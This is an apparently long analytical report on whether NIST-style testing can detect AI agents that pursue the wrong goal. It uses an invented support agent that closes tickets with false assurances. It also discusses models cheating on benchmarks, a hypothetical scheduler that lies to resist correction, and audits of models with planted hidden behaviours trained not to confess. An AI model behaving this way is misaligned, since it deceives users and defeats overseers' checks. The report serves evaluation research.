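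Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose a simpler condition, that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success requires that capability. They developed it for agents that exploit weaknesses in tests. They audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks, using a language model as the judge, and found evidence of such exploitation in 67% of the records from one science benchmark. The coin agent doesn't exploit a weakness in its test, but the condition applies to goals too. An agent can succeed in an ordinary level without seeking the coin, so its success there can't show that the coin is its goal.

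Language models increasingly act as judges in this way, and a judge is another indicator that needs validating. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these judges. In that framework, a measure is reliable if its scores stay stable over time, so a judge could be perfectly reliable while consistently giving credit for the wrong thing.

Even studies designed to find dangerous behaviour have trouble with validity. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of general-purpose AI systems for construct, content and external validity, and none had high external validity. They judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization "weakly plausible", meaning that it supports the risk but has significant weaknesses. This rating isn't an estimate of probability, and it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The research doesn't give evaluators a proven method for testing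 whether a language model has a wrong goal.

### What an honest evaluator could record

Of the NIST terms, validation is the most useful for detecting a wrong goal, because it lets an evaluator fault an agent that performs steadily but doesn't do what its developers wanted. This works only if there is a requirement that an agent pursuing the proxy goal would fail to meet, and evidence from a test where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

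Construct validity is a property of the test, though it arguably deserves more of the credit because it can lead an evaluator to look for a separating condition. An evaluator who discovers that a coin count can't distinguish seeking coins from running right has found a fault in the count, but still doesn't know which of the two the agent has learned to do.

The discovery does limit what the evaluator can conclude about validation. The ISO definition requires "objective evidence" that the system meets its requirements. If the requirement is to get the coin wherever it lies and nobody has moved the coin, that evidence doesn't exist. The evaluator should record that the agent is validated only for levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The record would be the same for an agent that really seeks coins, so it wouldn't identify the wrong goal. But the organisation couldn't then present the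 95% as proof that the agent does what its developers intended.

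## Would following NIST's testing guidance expose the wrong goal?

An organisation could follow NIST's guidance conscientiously and still miss a wrong goal, mostly because of choices it makes before testing. The guidance contains much of what a tester would need, but often only as a suggestion. The AI RMF sets out the steps, and its companion, the Playbook, contains most of the suggestions. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework.

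The coin agent is too simple to show how this might happen in a business, so the next example uses a customer-support agent and invented figures.

### An agent that closes tickets

An online shop trains a language-model agent to handle customers' requests, which the shop's helpdesk software stores as "tickets". The agent can look up orders, give refunds, file claims with couriers, pass a ticket to staff, or close it. In training, staff contact each customer after a week, and the agent gets a reward only if it has solved the customer's problem. The shop would endorse every reward, so the feedback is correct.

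Nearly all the training tickets are simple requests, such as changing a delivery address or getting a copy of a receipt, and the agent can solve the problem and close the ticket within a minute. About one ticket in 100 is slow because the solution depends on somebody else, such as a courier who has to find a missing parcel. An agent with the intended goal would file a claim and leave a slow ticket open. This agent has learned to close tickets instead, so it tells the customer that the parcel is on its way and closes the ticket, though sometimes the parcel does turn up.

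The shop then puts the agent to work on all its tickets, and half of those are slow.

| | Simple tickets | Slow tickets | Test set (1% slow) | After launch (50% slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes the ticket within a day | 97% | 96% | 97% | 96.5% |
| Customer's problem has gone after a week | 95% | 45% | 94.5% | 70% |

The agent still has the skill to handle slow tickets. If staff tell it to leave them open until the parcel arrives, it files the claims correctly and solves 90% of those problems. Slow tickets were so rare in training that the rewards did little to correct the agent, as with the rare separating levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes.

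### Writing down what the agent is for

Under Map 1.1, the shop documents the agent's intended purposes, the setting where it will work, its users' expectations, and the underlying assumptions. A natural entry for the purpose would be "resolve customer tickets". But "resolved" is also a common status label for closed tickets, so this entry fits the proxy goal as well as the intended one. The tester would have to add that a ticket counts as resolved only if the customer no longer has the problem a week later.

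The request for assumptions could help even more. If somebody writes "we assume that a closed ticket is a solved problem", a colleague who deals with couriers can explain when that is false. But people rarely write down an assumption they haven't noticed making.

Map 2.3 covers test planning, including the design of experiments, the choice of data, and construct validation. Suppose the shop uses the share of tickets closed to measure problems solved, because the helpdesk software counts closures automatically. To validate this measure, the shop compares closures with the staff's follow-up calls on the test set. If the agent closed every ticket it solved, the two agree on 97.5% of tickets, and the shop records the measure as valid. The same comparison on slow tickets alone would show only 49% agreement, but to run it, the tester would first have to recognise slow tickets as a separate type.

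A mistake under Map affects the later steps. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation chooses metrics for the "AI risks enumerated during the Map function", starting with the most significant. If the organisation did not list a wrong goal as a risk, it will not choose a metric for it.

Measure 1.1 also has the organisation document any risks that it will not or cannot measure. The shop might list the agent's long-term effect on customer loyalty but leave out the wrong goal, because nobody has thought of it. The tester would have to add an entry such as "not measured: whether the agent solves problems or only closes tickets, where the two differ". Anyone reading the test results would then know about the gap, even if the shop never found a way to measure the difference.

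NIST also suggests recording "considered but unused metrics" and the reasons for choosing the others. If someone at the shop proposed making follow-up calls after launch and a manager rejected them as too expensive, this record would show it. An outside assessor could then ask what the cheaper measure misses.

Under Measure 1.3, organisations involve people who didn't develop the system and, where necessary, its users. The Playbook's explanation of this step describes current AI systems as brittle and says they "do not transfer well outside of the training environment". That description fits a capability failure better than this case, since the agent's skill in closing tickets transfers almost perfectly. But the same passage recommends looking beyond averages to "pockets of failures" with potentially significant costs. Slow tickets are such a pocket, and an experienced support worker could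 probably have pointed them out before launch.

### Realistic tickets or revealing ones?

Measure 2.3 calls for tests in conditions similar to those of deployment. If the shop assumes that the live queue will resemble the training tickets, it will test the agent on the set with 1% slow tickets. The result will look good whether the shop records that the agent closes 97% of the tickets or makes the follow-up calls and records that the agent solves 94.5%.

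If a shop knew that half its live tickets would be slow, it could build a test set to match. The agent would still close 96.5% of the tickets but would solve only 70%. Following Measure 2.3 literally would then reveal a fault, provided that the shop had predicted its queue correctly and counted solved problems rather than closed tickets. To see that the fault is a wrong goal, the tester would also have to look at how the agent handled the slow tickets.

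NIST suggests documenting how the test setting differs from the deployment environment, which could prompt the shop to compare the two queues. It also suggests working with experts to turn notable features of the setting into test scenarios, and a missing parcel would be an obvious one.

Realistic tests reveal the fault here only because slow tickets are common after launch. If they made up just 1% of the live queue, a realistic sample of 1,000 tickets would contain about ten, and the agent's failures on them would lower its overall score by only half a percentage point. A tester looking for a wrong goal would rather collect 500 slow tickets. The agent would solve about 45% of them. That result would be alarming, but it would greatly understate how well the agent does on the live queue.

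The shop can resolve this conflict by testing 500 tickets of each kind and reporting the two scores separately. It can then weight each score by that kind's share of live tickets to calculate the expected live result as 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 45% = 94.5%. This takes more work than testing a single realistic sample.

The conflict is harder to resolve if no realistic ticket separates the goals. Testers might then have to invent an odd situation, such as disabling the agent's ability to close tickets to see whether it still works on the problem. A reviewer could reasonably object that this will never happen in the shop. The agent might also behave strangely because the situation confuses it, which would show nothing about its goal. But the shop's business may change, and a test that uses only today's tickets can't show what the agent will do then.

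NIST's guidance covers testing in unusual situations but gives it less prominence. The framework itself requires testing in conditions similar to deployment, while the advice to test "scenarios that differ from the operational environment" is one of the Playbook's many suggestions for Measure 2.5. An organisation with little time could skip those tests and still say that it followed the framework.

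### Watching the agent at work

After launch, the shop monitors the agent under Measure 2.4. NIST recommends comparing live metrics with those from earlier tests, checking statistically for changes in inputs and outputs, and setting alerts for those changes. The input alert would go off, because the share of slow tickets has jumped from 1% to 50%. But the shop's metric, the share of tickets closed, falls only from 97% to 96.5%, and the agent's messages are as polite as before. A report that followed the guidance literally would record that the inputs changed and the agent maintained its level of performance.

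Some figures might even improve. If a customer's parcel never arrives, they may open another ticket, and the agent will probably close that one too. Its unsolved problems would then increase the number of tickets it closes each week.

NIST's explanation of drift fits this case well. As the environment changes, a system may no longer meet "the assumptions and limitations of the original design", and the shop's design rested on the assumption that closed tickets were solved problems. To detect the fault, the tester would have to continue the follow-up calls after launch. NIST suggests checking outputs against "new collected ground-truth information as it becomes available". Follow-up calls on 200 slow tickets would be enough to narrow the estimated share solved to between roughly 38% and 52%. Counting repeat tickets from the same customer would take less work, but it would miss customers who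 give up.

NIST also advises considering feedback loops whenever live metrics differ from test metrics. If the shop retrained the agent on live tickets and rewarded it for each one it closed, the feedback would become incorrect. Retraining would then strengthen the fault and turn a misgeneralized goal into specification gaming.

### Stress tests and safe failure

Under Measure 2.6, which concerns safety, an organisation shows that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST suggests stress-testing the system under likely scenarios, such as heavy load, and beyond its known limitations. It also suggests chaos engineering, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

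Suppose the shop sends the agent ten times the usual number of tickets and then disconnects the courier's tracking service. The agent keeps answering promptly, nothing crashes, and no refund goes to the wrong person, so the shop records a pass.

Disconnecting the tracking service also happens to create a separating condition. With no way to find out where a parcel is, an agent with the intended goal would tell the customer so and leave the ticket open or hand it to staff. This agent tells customers that their parcels are on the way and closes the tickets. To notice this, the tester would have to check what happened to the tickets as well as whether the system kept running. NIST's advice to track "multiple performance quality and error metrics" would support checking both.

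Safe failure is harder to apply to a wrong goal because the usual safeguards depend on signs of trouble. NIST's suggested statistics include downtime, injuries and out-of-range performance. The agent causes no downtime, and its closure rate stays within the normal range. It could have a working procedure for handing difficult tickets to staff and never use it, because no ticket is difficult to close.

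The shop might also give this step little attention, since the Playbook reserves thorough safety testing for systems that may endanger life, health, property or the environment. That would be reasonable for a shop that sells books, but not for one that sells insulin pumps, where the same agent would be closing tickets about faulty pumps.

### When to switch the agent off

Under Manage 2.4, the shop sets up ways to override, disconnect or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and makes someone responsible for using them. This wording applies to a system pursuing the wrong goal better than the definition of robustness does, because it covers bad outcomes even when performance looks steady.

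The shop could comply by installing an off switch, testing it, and putting a manager in charge of it. But the manager would have no reason to use it if the screen showed only that 96.5% of tickets had been closed. The tester would have to add a trigger based on solved problems, preferably one for each type of ticket. For example, the shop could send all slow tickets to staff if the agent solved fewer than 85% of them in a month. The agent could keep handling simple tickets, where its goal does no harm.

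### Does the later guidance mention learned goals?

NIST has published several more specialised documents since the AI RMF, including the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, and a system acquiring the wrong goal isn't one of them. The nearest is "human-AI configuration", which covers problems in how people and AI systems interact, such as people relying on a system too much.

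NIST came closer in its April 2024 draft, where the same heading included misaligned or mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The final version, published that July, leaves these out. NIST explains there that it concentrated on risks with existing evidence and did not consider speculative risks from more advanced future systems. By then, researchers had demonstrated goal misgeneralization in games but had much less evidence about language models, so the omission is defensible.

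Following the guidance could still lead the shop to misclassify the fault. The agent tells customers that their parcels are on their way without having the data to confirm it. The profile calls confidently stated false content "confabulation", and an evaluator could fairly use that label. The shop might then give the agent better tracking data, and the agent would truthfully tell customers that their parcels were lost but still close their tickets.

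### Who knows enough to notice?

NIST says more about goals that people set than about goals that systems acquire. In NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard on TEVV, validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's specific requirements.

This matters if the shop buys the agent instead of training it. The seller can verify that the agent meets a specification such as "closes 95% of tickets within a day", but only the shop can validate that it meets the shop's needs. NIST also observes that developers often don't know how others will use their model, while users know the context but lack the developers' technical insight. Here, the seller knows that nearly all the training tickets were simple, and the shop knows that half of its own are slow. Someone would have to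 compare the two facts to see the danger, because each looks harmless alone.

The outline also covers objectives that are hard to measure. NIST warns that if an organisation tests "system security" by looking only at the model, the findings won't reflect the security of the whole system. Counting closed tickets as solved problems is a similar mistake. NIST's example of user satisfaction suggests a remedy. An organisation could break satisfaction down into detailed metrics that a program can check, or keep the concept broad and survey users. The shop could likewise stop counting closures and ask customers whether they still have the problem. NIST warns that this approach can cost more and be less precise, and some customers will answer carelessly. But the question would be about the intended goal.

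In July 2026, NIST's project page still had only an outline of the TEVV standard, although a companion draft on documentation had become a full public draft. In August, NIST opened *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment. It sets out a draft four-stage method that covers agents as well as other AI systems.

An article in Corporate Compliance Insights explains why the method starts with an organisation's objectives. Its author has seen organisations become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Starting with objectives should make this less likely. But if the shop's objective is "close more tickets without hiring staff", it could complete all four stages and conclude that the agent is a success.

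### What would human testers notice?

NIST has also tried out a method of its own. NIST (2025) reports on the pilot of a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in a document numbered NIST AI 700-2. The pilot tested chatbots in three scenarios: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and planning trips. It combined three kinds of testing:

- In model testing, each chatbot answered a fixed set of prompts.
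- In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules.
- In field testing, people used it as they might in real life and then filled in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators also judged the conversations, 508 in all.

Unlike the AI RMF, the report defines validity. For ARIA, it is "the degree to which application output met the requirements for the intended use". NIST also introduces "contextual robustness", which keeps the usual wording about a level of performance but includes real-world contexts and "related user expectations" among the circumstances. Customers who report a missing parcel expect to receive it or get their money back, so considering those expectations brings the evaluator closer to the intended goal.

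NIST published example scores for validity and reliability, on a scale from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). The columns describe different applications and tasks, so NIST advises against comparing them.

| | Trip planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

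Each kind of testing produced the worst score for one of the three chatbots, which supports using all three kinds. The overall score in each column equals the worst of the three scores above it. A rule like this would be valuable for the support agent. If the fixed prompts covered only simple tickets and the field test included missing parcels, good results on the other tests couldn't offset a bad field result.

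However, the field test's scoring could still hide a warning. The published figures match a calculation that takes the median of the users' scores on five questions and then averages it with the annotators' score. For the TV chatbot, the users' scores were 5, 5, 5, 1.67 and 0, so the median was 5. The 0, the best possible score, came from the question on whether the chatbot had revealed spoilers, and a 10 there would have given the same median. If the shop asked five such questions and only one was about whether the agent had solved the problem, the answers to that one might not change the result.

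Timing is another difficulty, because testers in the pilot filled in the questionnaire straight after the conversation. They rated qualities such as how helpful and satisfying the information was. A customer who has just heard that a parcel is on its way might give high marks for both, so the shop would have to ask again a week later to learn whether the parcel had arrived.

Annotators would face the same problem, because a transcript ends too early to show whether the parcel arrived. Even in the pilot, where they only had to judge what the chatbot wrote, they answered in 111 of 964 uncalibrated judgements that they couldn't determine whether it had broken a rule.

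Red teamers would be well placed to find the fault if they knew to look for it. In the pilot, NIST counted a violation when a chatbot released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. Those violations concern information, and closing a ticket too early is an action, so the shop would have to write its own rule against it. But the questionnaire also asked red teamers about harmful results outside the planned scenario, and a curious tester could mention the early closing there. Mark Przybocki of NIST similarly says in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can help reveal impacts "not known ahead of time".

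### Would a better benchmark help?

Most evaluators rely on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program scores, and which cost less than human testers. CAISI, NIST's centre for evaluating AI models, published draft guidance on these benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. CAISI acknowledges in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), that such tests can't meet every objective, but says they may suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, leaves evaluations of agents out of its own guide and lists the NIST draft as one place to look for help.

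The draft contains a recommendation that could have stopped the shop's mistake early. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI wants evaluators to document what each benchmark measures and whether it matches their objective directly or only as a proxy. The shop would have to write "proxy for solved problems" beside "tickets closed within a day". Smith also reports that CAISI considers benchmarks less effective for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. Customer support is all three, so a shop that followed the draft might decide not to rely on a benchmark at all.

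In its comment on the draft, Princeton University points out that the draft focuses on what models can do, and asks for reliability to become a distinct objective alongside capability. This proposal would give the shop several new tests, some more revealing than others.

Repeated runs would show that this agent is as consistent as the coin agent. Tests that reword the customers' messages, change the data format and simulate faults would show that it copes with those changes too. None of these tests changes the share of slow tickets, so the agent could pass them all while still pursuing the wrong goal.

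Asking the agent to predict its own success could be more revealing. If it gives a 95% chance that a customer will have the parcel within a week, and the true figure for slow tickets is 45%, the mismatch is plain. But the question has to mention the parcel, because an agent asked only how likely it is to complete the ticket could answer 96% and be right.

The most promising test searches the full record of an agent's actions for broken rules. The Princeton researchers did this on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, using a language model to check each record against rules set in advance. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Final accuracy scores would not have revealed this. The shop could add the rule "do not close a ticket while the customer is waiting for a parcel" and find hundreds of violations in a day.

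Some of NIST's other recent work improves benchmarks in ways that wouldn't help here. NIST AI 800-3 presents a statistical method that often measures the uncertainty in benchmark results more precisely, and demonstrates it on 22 language models. For the shop, this could narrow the margin of error around 94.5%, but that figure would still describe the wrong mix of tickets. NIST has also launched a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. That prevents a model from memorising the answers, but this agent hasn't memorised any and would do just as well on unseen tickets of the usual kind.

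### Borrowing from the search for cheats

CAISI's work on models that cheat in evaluations is more useful, although it concerns a different fault. Hamin and Edelman divide the cases they found into "solution contamination", where a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, such as in an online walkthrough, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. They report shares of successful cheating, such as 0.3% for online answers on Cybench, a set of security challenges. These figures are lower bounds because a search can miss cases.

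When judging whether a test is valid, NIST considers only whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. It doesn't try to establish whether the model understood that it was breaking the spirit of the task. This approach would suit the shop, which could mark a prematurely closed ticket as a failure without determining the agent's goal.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how to do this on a large scale. CAISI uses language models to review the records of each test, and the models became more reliable when they were given information about the intended solution. CAISI found it useful to start with overzealous reviewers that flagged every successful run that differed from this solution, and then have people check the results. If the shop told its reviewers that the intended solution to a missing parcel is to file a claim and leave the ticket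 open, they would flag nearly every slow ticket. They would find nothing on simple tickets, because an agent with the wrong goal handles those correctly.

CAISI also recommends stating the rules clearly in the prompt. For the security test in which models had crashed the server, CAISI added a rule that such attempts would count as failures. Clear rules make scores fairer, but they can make a wrong goal harder to see. If the shop's test prompt says "never close a ticket before the parcel arrives", the agent will solve 90% of the slow tickets. That result is a good guide to its work after launch only if the live prompt contains the same rule. It also doesn't show how the agent will handle a new kind of slow ticket that no rule covers.

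One of the experiments that NIST cites comes close to a deliberate separating condition. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which a model could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The shop could similarly add tickets with no solution, such as a request to replace a one-off item that the courier has destroyed. An agent with the intended goal would explain this to the customer or hand the ticket to staff. If the agent instead promised a replacement and closed the ticket, the test would expose its wrong goal, even if the shop had never thought about slow tickets.

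## Does it matter whether a wrong goal is recorded as lost competence?

Suppose the online shop finally tests its support agent on slow tickets and finds that it solves only 45% of them. The shop could record a low success rate, as it would for an agent that kept filling in the courier's claim form wrongly. Or it could record that the agent is skilled but closes tickets instead of solving problems. The first entry would probably lead a manager to pay for a more capable model or better tracking data. The second might lead the same manager to change the agent's training or stop it from closing slow tickets.

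### The repair may depend on the fault

An improvement that cures lost competence can make a wrong goal more harmful, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue. Their example is a system that chooses its actions by planning, with the help of two models it has learned from experience:

- The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state of the world, s_t, from the previous state and the action the system took there.
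- The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts how much reward, r_t, that state will bring.

The system evaluates many sequences of actions. It uses the transition model to predict where each one leads and the reward model to estimate the total reward along the way, then favours the sequences with the highest totals.

Either model can be wrong in a new situation. A coin agent that planned this way would fall into pits if its transition model was wrong about how far it could jump. If its reward model gave a high value to the right-hand end of the level and none to the coin, the agent would plan good routes to the wrong place. Improving the transition model would fix the jumps but not the reward model, so the agent would reach the wrong place more reliably.

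Recording a wrong goal as lost competence does little harm in the coin game, but it would matter more for the agent that followed an "anti-expert" bot and lost points at every wrong sphere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clumsy follower reaches five wrong spheres in a game and a skilled one reaches nine. If each sphere loses the agent a point, the clumsy follower scores −5 and the skilled one −9. Developers who diagnosed lost competence and improved the agent's skill would therefore lower its score.

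The argument is clearest for systems that predict and evaluate with separate parts. The real coin agent had no transition model, and Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how far such systems plan towards goals internally. They claim only that the usual improvements "may be ineffective or harmful" when the goal is wrong. The shop's manager would still want to know that before paying for a more capable model.

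### When skill makes a failure worse

A system that has lost its competence tends to fail without steering toward any particular outcome. Reaching a very bad outcome often takes many correct steps. To empty a company's bank account, for example, an agent has to find the account, get past the security checks and make the transfers, and a confused agent will probably fail at one of these steps. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas an incapable agent poses only the risk of accidents.

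The word "only" understates how serious some accidents can be. A self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians could kill someone without competently pursuing a wrong goal, while the coin agent's wrong goal harms nobody. The argument is about the worst possible outcome, so it applies most strongly to systems that can take many different actions with few limits.

Shah and colleagues make the same argument from coherence. Random errors partly cancel out, while actions directed at one outcome add up. Their best evidence is the agent that followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Their other cases are hypothetical. In one, developers train an AI scheduler before the COVID-19 pandemic, when a user, Alice, always met her friends in restaurants. It learns to arrange meetings in restaurants instead of wherever Alice prefers. When she asks for a video call during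 the pandemic, the scheduler tries to persuade her by mentioning the restaurant's curry, then falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

An incompetent scheduler might book the wrong day, and Alice would notice and correct it. The scheduler in the story uses its skill to talk her out of the correction. If skilled systems with wrong goals do resist correction like this, there is a strong case for recording wrong goals separately from lost competence, because people usually limit damage by stepping in when something looks wrong. But the story is only an illustration. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their experimental examples to show the failure, so those examples tell us little about how likely it is in practice.

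Recording wrong goals separately could also help investigators decide where to look. Shah and colleagues expect the worst cases to involve a system that has information showing its behaviour is unwanted and hides that behaviour. Tools that examine a system's internal workings might find such information, but an organisation that had recorded only "low success rate" would have no particular reason to use them.

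### What the examples don't prove

The first argument against recording wrong goals separately is that the evidence for them is uncertain. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed six AI researchers, none of them sceptical about such risks. Hadshar found the evidence for goal misgeneralization "reasonably speculative", partly because all the examples came from demonstrations rather than systems in use, and some involved crude differences between training and testing. Researchers could also observe only behaviour, so they couldn't know which goal a system had learned, or whether it had learned one.

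Victoria Krakovna, one of the interviewees and a co-author of Shah and colleagues' paper, described "goal misgeneralization" as a shorthand for behaviour that generalizes in a coherent but unwanted way, and said that a system might just be "following the wrong heuristic". This concedes little, because the paper's definition doesn't require a system to represent its goal internally. But a reader who sees "pursues the wrong goal" in a test report may well think it means more than following a wrong heuristic.

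Hadshar also notes that the two failures are often hard to tell apart. For example, software that learned to classify skin tumours from photographs treated rulers as a sign of cancer, because the malignant tumours more often had a ruler beside them. One could say that it detects rulers competently and has the wrong goal, or that it's bad at detecting cancer, but a hospital would reject it either way.

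That example supports judging systems by their outcomes, at least in a framework as broad as NIST's AI RMF, which covers tumour classifiers and credit-scoring programs as well as agents. Organisations asked to state their system's real goal would often have to guess, but nearly all could state what the system achieved and whom it harmed.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed at a goal. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. If a mouse in a maze heads for the cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. Observers can keep adding details to get slightly different goals that all fit everything the mouse has done so far. Similarly, the support agent's record might fit "close tickets", "close tickets within a day" and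 "close tickets while the customer is calm".

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The second program did no better than chance. They say it failed because very different settings can produce the same behaviour. However, the networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the second program may have been unsuited to the job. The result is therefore weak evidence that the goals of a large language model are undetectable.

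They propose running a system in realistic simulations and observing how it behaves and what harm it does, rather than attributing goals to it. The shop could do this by running its agent on imitation customers for a simulated month. The simulation would reveal the fault only if some of the customers' parcels went missing, so somebody would still have to think of a condition that separates the intended goal from the wrong one. But the shop could act on what it saw without first deciding what the agent's goal was.

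### Is it only underspecification?

Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification when several models fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues demonstrated this in several fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They retrained the same model with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. The retrained models got the same test scores but performed differently on unfamiliar kinds of data.

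In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) used this idea to explain why the mouse that learned to reach a yellow line then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They built a simpler maze that cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, which let them train over 1,000 agents and run more than 10 million test games.

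The agents receive an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that each agent comes to rely on one of the two more or less by chance, and that this shapes its later preferences. When they offered agents a green line and a yellow gem, some chose the gem and many others chose the line. An agent that relied on the red grid would choose the gem, because a green line barely shows up there.

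The results partly support this explanation. In mazes with a black background, agents that differed only in their random seed split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how agents chose between a red line and a yellow gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek claim to have explained only part of the behaviour.

If they are right, "it wants yellow things" is a misleading description of the mouse. Their account also leads to useful advice that doesn't mention goals. A finding about one trained system may not hold after retraining, even if only the seed changes, so the shop should repeat its tests on slow tickets every time it retrains the agent.

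Shah and colleagues discuss a remedy that also requires no view about goals. Developers train several systems that all fit the training data and ask a person to decide whenever the systems disagree. The shop could train five support agents and send a ticket to staff if only some of them would close it. This would work well for the mice that split between red and green. It would have failed in the coin game, because Langosco and colleagues got the same result with several random seeds. Five coin agents would probably all have run to the right, so there would have been no disagreement for a person to resolve.

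Underspecification explains why training leaves a system's later behaviour open, as researchers on both sides accept. Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as one kind of underspecification problem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek keep the term "goal misgeneralization" in their title. But underspecification covers both lost competence and competent pursuit of the wrong goal. An agent that falls into the first unfamiliar pit may have fitted the training data just as well as one that runs past the coin. Recording a failure as "underspecified" therefore gives its cause but not what went wrong.

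Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured each agent's preference by which object it reached first, and its capability by the number of steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96. They needed both measures because a single score would have mixed changes in preference with losses of skill. When they changed the line's colour to green, many agents changed their preference and kept their skill, but when they changed it to blue, some agents lost their skill.

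### Telling a goal from a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues did separate the two failures in their calculation on a small grid, but under very favourable conditions. They had built the paths themselves, and their list of candidate goals included every square the agent could reach, so the wrong goal was certain to be on it. The broken system also moved at random, which is the easiest kind of breakdown to recognise. A more regular breakdown could be mistaken for a goal, as with the robot that can't find its charging station.

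An observer with enough control can in principle identify a system's goal from its behaviour alone. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), this requires the observer to see everything relevant and be able to design new environments for the system. The system must also pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to each new environment. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

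It is easier to ask how fully a system uses its skill on an assigned task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by using its capabilities fully. An agent that does as well as its skill allows scores 1, even if it does the task badly. An agent that performs at chance level scores 0, and one that does worse than chance scores below 0. In the paper's block-building tests, an agent that is poor at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 by doing as well as its measuring allows.

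The measure distinguishes the shop's agent from a clumsy agent with the same success rate. The shop's agent normally solves 45% of slow tickets, but it solves 90% when staff tell it to leave them open until the parcel arrives. If an agent acting at random would solve none, the shop's agent achieves half of what its skill allows and scores 0.5. A clumsy agent that also solves 45%, and does no better with any instruction or hint, would score 1.

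The shop could do this calculation without deciding what its agent is pursuing, so the score doesn't identify the wrong goal. An agent that cut corners to save time could also score 0.5. The calculation depends on a good estimate of the agent's skill. If staff never find the right instruction, they will underestimate what the agent can do, and its wrong goal will look like lost competence.

### Searching language models for planted behaviours

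Researchers can test an auditor more directly by planting a behaviour in a language model and checking whether the auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some resemble goals, such as steering conversations to make the user emotionally attached, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Others are closer to habits, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on.

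The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, also in two ways. Combining the fourteen behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

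The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if a third language model judged any of the ten correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. Some tools forced or prompted the model to produce unusual kinds of text, and others examined or altered its internal workings.

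| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, from many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Replies that the model began with words chosen for it, from many such prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Replies after researchers adjusted the model's internal workings towards honesty | 22.3% |

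How the researchers trained the model mattered as much as the tools. Across all the tools, auditors succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

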